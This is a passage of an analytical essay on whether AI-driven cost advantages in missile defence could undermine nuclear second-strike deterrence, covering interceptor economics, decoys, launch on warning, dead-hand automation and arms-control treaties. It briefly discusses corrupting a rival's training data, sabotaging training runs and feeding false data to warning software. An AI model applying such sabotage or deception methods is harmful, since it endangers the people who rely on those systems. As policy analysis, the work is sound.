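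The formula also gives the leader a reason to automate. Against the faster missile, the leader would need 64 percent fewer interceptors if software cut the delay from 60 seconds to 20. Waiting for an officer's approval could therefore cost billions of dollars. Firing without that approval would clearly be delegation of control, though over a defensive weapon rather than a nuclear launch. If the software mistook a rival's satellite launch for an attack and destroyed it, the rival might conclude that a war had begun.

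Missiles that get through the boost phase release their warheads, along with any decoys. In the vacuum of space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Ground-based interceptors have to attack every object that looks like a warhead. They carry kill vehicles, small craft that destroy their targets by colliding with them.

Pimpale thinks improved ground-based interceptors could very probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. If each kill vehicle had a 55 percent chance of success, the leader would need about ten per warhead to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. If a $3 million interceptor carried 20 kill vehicles, that would take 160 interceptors and cost $480 million. Adding nine convincing decoys per warhead would raise the cost to $4.8 billion, an increase of $1.5 million per decoy.

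At present prices, the same decoy would cost the leader far more, because ten of today's $70 million interceptors, with one kill vehicle each, cost $700 million. Pimpale is therefore right that cheap interceptors could greatly weaken the defender's advantage. But $1.5 million is still probably much more than a simple decoy costs, so the advantage might not disappear.

Pimpale proposes identifying decoys by testing each object with a laser. A pulse would vaporise a thin layer of the object's surface, and the recoil would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a warhead. The follower could build heavier decoys, but its missiles could then carry fewer warheads. Software could also learn to tell decoys from warheads by their radar and heat signatures, but in the 80,000 Hours interview Winter-Levy points out that rivals have good reason to hide the data needed for this, or to distort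 it during missile tests.

A follower that couldn't get enough missiles through might try other ways of delivering nuclear weapons, such as torpedoes, stealth bombers or bombs smuggled into the leader's country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* counts these among the main obstacles to a complete defence. Pimpale considers nuclear torpedoes a minor threat, because sonar near coastal cities could detect them and ordinary torpedoes could destroy them.

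### How large an AI lead the argument needs

Pimpale assumes that the follower's costs stay the same, but any follower with its own AI industry would also cut its costs, only later. If AI halves the price of military hardware every *H* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's cost advantage is

$$A = 2^{L/H}$$

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. If costs halved every year, that lead would make American hardware only 1.5 times cheaper. Making it ten times cheaper would require a lead of about 40 months. A seven-month lead would achieve this only if costs halved roughly every two months, which seems unlikely for products that need factories, test flights and launches.

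The lead could grow, because Pimpale expects better AI to speed up AI research, which would help whoever is already ahead. Governments may also start guarding AI methods as military secrets, while today researchers change companies and take what they know with them. But even unlimited AI would eventually have to wait for people to run physical experiments. Pimpale adds that slower AI progress would tend to favour China, because it has more industrial capacity.

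*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to improve its weapons. This conclusion is much less certain for Russia, which has many nuclear weapons but hardly any capacity to compete in AI, and least certain for the smaller nuclear powers. The essay argues that nuclear weapons only buy time for states without AI.

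Russia might lose a spending race even if the cost-exchange ratio stayed in its favour. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could spend up to fifteen dollars for each Russian dollar without using a larger share of its income than Russia. Russia's best protection is the size of the arsenal it already has. Pimpale thinks that even an AI-assisted defence probably couldn't stop an intact arsenal, so the United States would still have to destroy most of Russia's weapons first.

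A follower could also try to close the gap by stealing the leader's AI or slowing its development. Pimpale estimates that a combination of cyberattacks, such as corrupting training data and sabotaging training runs, could delay the leader by several months. That might erase much of a seven-month lead but would barely reduce a lead of several years. Bombing data centres would be far more dangerous. Many American ones are close to Washington, so a conventional missile aimed at them could look like a nuclear strike on the government.

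### What the leader can't hide or test

Pimpale expects that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm a rival. An effective missile defence alone would take three to five years to build. AI is well suited to designing a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands of them on schedule depends on practical knowledge that manufacturers may never have written down.

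The follower could watch the leader build the constellation. Launching a hundred thousand one-tonne interceptors would take about 1,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Over three to five years, that means 200 to 330 launches a year, and replacing the constellation every five years would take another 200 a year indefinitely. Pimpale accepts that nobody could disguise a programme of this size and that past missile defence efforts have led rivals to build more warheads. The leader would therefore have to improve its system faster than the follower could respond.

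The follower might still miss an improvement in the leader's search software. But if the leader also needs thousands of interceptors to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, the follower will probably have some warning before an attack becomes attractive.

The leading state would also have to trust a system that had never faced a real attack. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk losing several cities if it hadn't. Winter-Levy expects testing, military planning and political hesitation to slow a government down even if the technology arrived overnight.

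Pimpale suggests that the leader might not have to attack. If the leader built its forces openly, the follower might see that it had no chance and give in. But the threat would be believable only to the extent that the leader was confident in its defences. A follower that thought two or three of its missiles would get through could refuse.

### Using AI in factories and not in launch decisions

If Pimpale is right, a follower can't stay safe with old methods alone. It will need AI to design faster-burning engines and better decoys, and to build them cheaply. That is a strong reason to adopt AI, but it doesn't require delegating control to AI, such as the decision to launch. Engineers can spend months checking an AI's design and can test the engine before deploying it.

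Some of the arsenal may need little AI. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment and that long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology. A lagging state could buy modern AI for its decoys and keep old, simple equipment in its missiles, which would also make the missiles harder to hack.

### How missile defence could shorten the decision

A follower that can't keep up might resort to automated launch, which is dangerous. Missile defence gives it a powerful reason to launch on warning. Suppose it has 100 silos in one region. If it waits until after an attack to launch, one or two missiles survive, and the leader can stop them with 10,000 to 20,000 interceptors costing $2 billion to $4 billion. If all 100 missiles take off before the warheads land, the leader needs a million interceptors costing $200 billion. So a defence that can stop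 the surviving missiles is nearly useless if the follower strikes first or launches on warning.

The leader would try to prevent this by attacking quickly. Pimpale describes submarine missiles and weapons in orbit that could arrive in under ten minutes, while the follower's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond. Decision times could shrink well before such weapons exist, because Pimpale expects governments to rely more on launch on warning if they come to believe that AI may eventually make their own weapons vulnerable.

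A person would still make the decision. A government would have reason to go further and adopt a dead hand only if it couldn't afford enough survivable weapons, its leaders had too little time to decide, and it didn't trust officers to act in their place. Some governments might meet all three conditions, and North Korea seems closer to meeting them than China.

Missile defence could also lead a follower to consider weapons it would not have to launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile at home in the hope of causing a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would also harm the leader. Pimpale considers bombs designed to produce extra fallout, which the wind would carry abroad. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the follower would suffer far more than the leader. Few people would believe that a government would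 carry out such a threat, so the follower might be tempted to hand the decision to a machine.

But a follower is also the state least able to automate safely. Its warning software would probably be worse than its rival's, and the leader could use better AI to find flaws in it or feed it false data. The larger the AI gap, the more dangerous it would be for the follower to rely on AI for launch decisions.

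### Limiting sensors and interceptors by treaty

The two sides could instead limit the hardware the follower fears. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. The main difficulty is that the leader would give up an advantage. Pimpale argues that arms control worked in the past when the race cost both sides about the same.

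That underrates what the leader would gain. If its interceptors push a rival to adopt launch on warning, a false alarm could destroy the leader's own cities. McNamara wanted limits on missile defence because he expected to lose the race. An AI leader that expected to win would be harder to persuade, but it would still face years when its rival was frightened and armed.

Interceptors would be easier to limit than sensors. Each side could count the hundreds of rocket launches needed to put a large constellation of interceptors in orbit, though it might also need to inspect the cargo, since Pimpale warns that a state could disguise weapons as a data centre in space. Radar satellites have many peaceful uses, and only a rival's own intelligence service can see how well its software analyses the images. A cap on interceptors would help even if the leader kept getting better at finding its rival's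 missiles, because it would have no good way to stop the few it failed to destroy before launch.

Pimpale's longer essay proposes ways to make promises more reliable. AI inspectors could examine secret sites and then have their memories erased, so that they could report a violation without revealing anything else. The leader could also deposit missile designs or a recent AI model with a third party, which would release them to the follower if the leader broke the agreement. Both ideas are speculative. The follower would have to trust inspectors that probably ran on the leader's technology, and the leader would be reluctant to risk giving away its best designs.

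The follower might also have to offer the leader something in exchange for restraint, such as access to the follower's markets or minerals. Pimpale expects that the follower would have to offer more as the gap widens, because a leader that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to wait. The United States and China would therefore accept a limit on orbital interceptors more readily while neither could be sure whose interceptors the limit would restrict.
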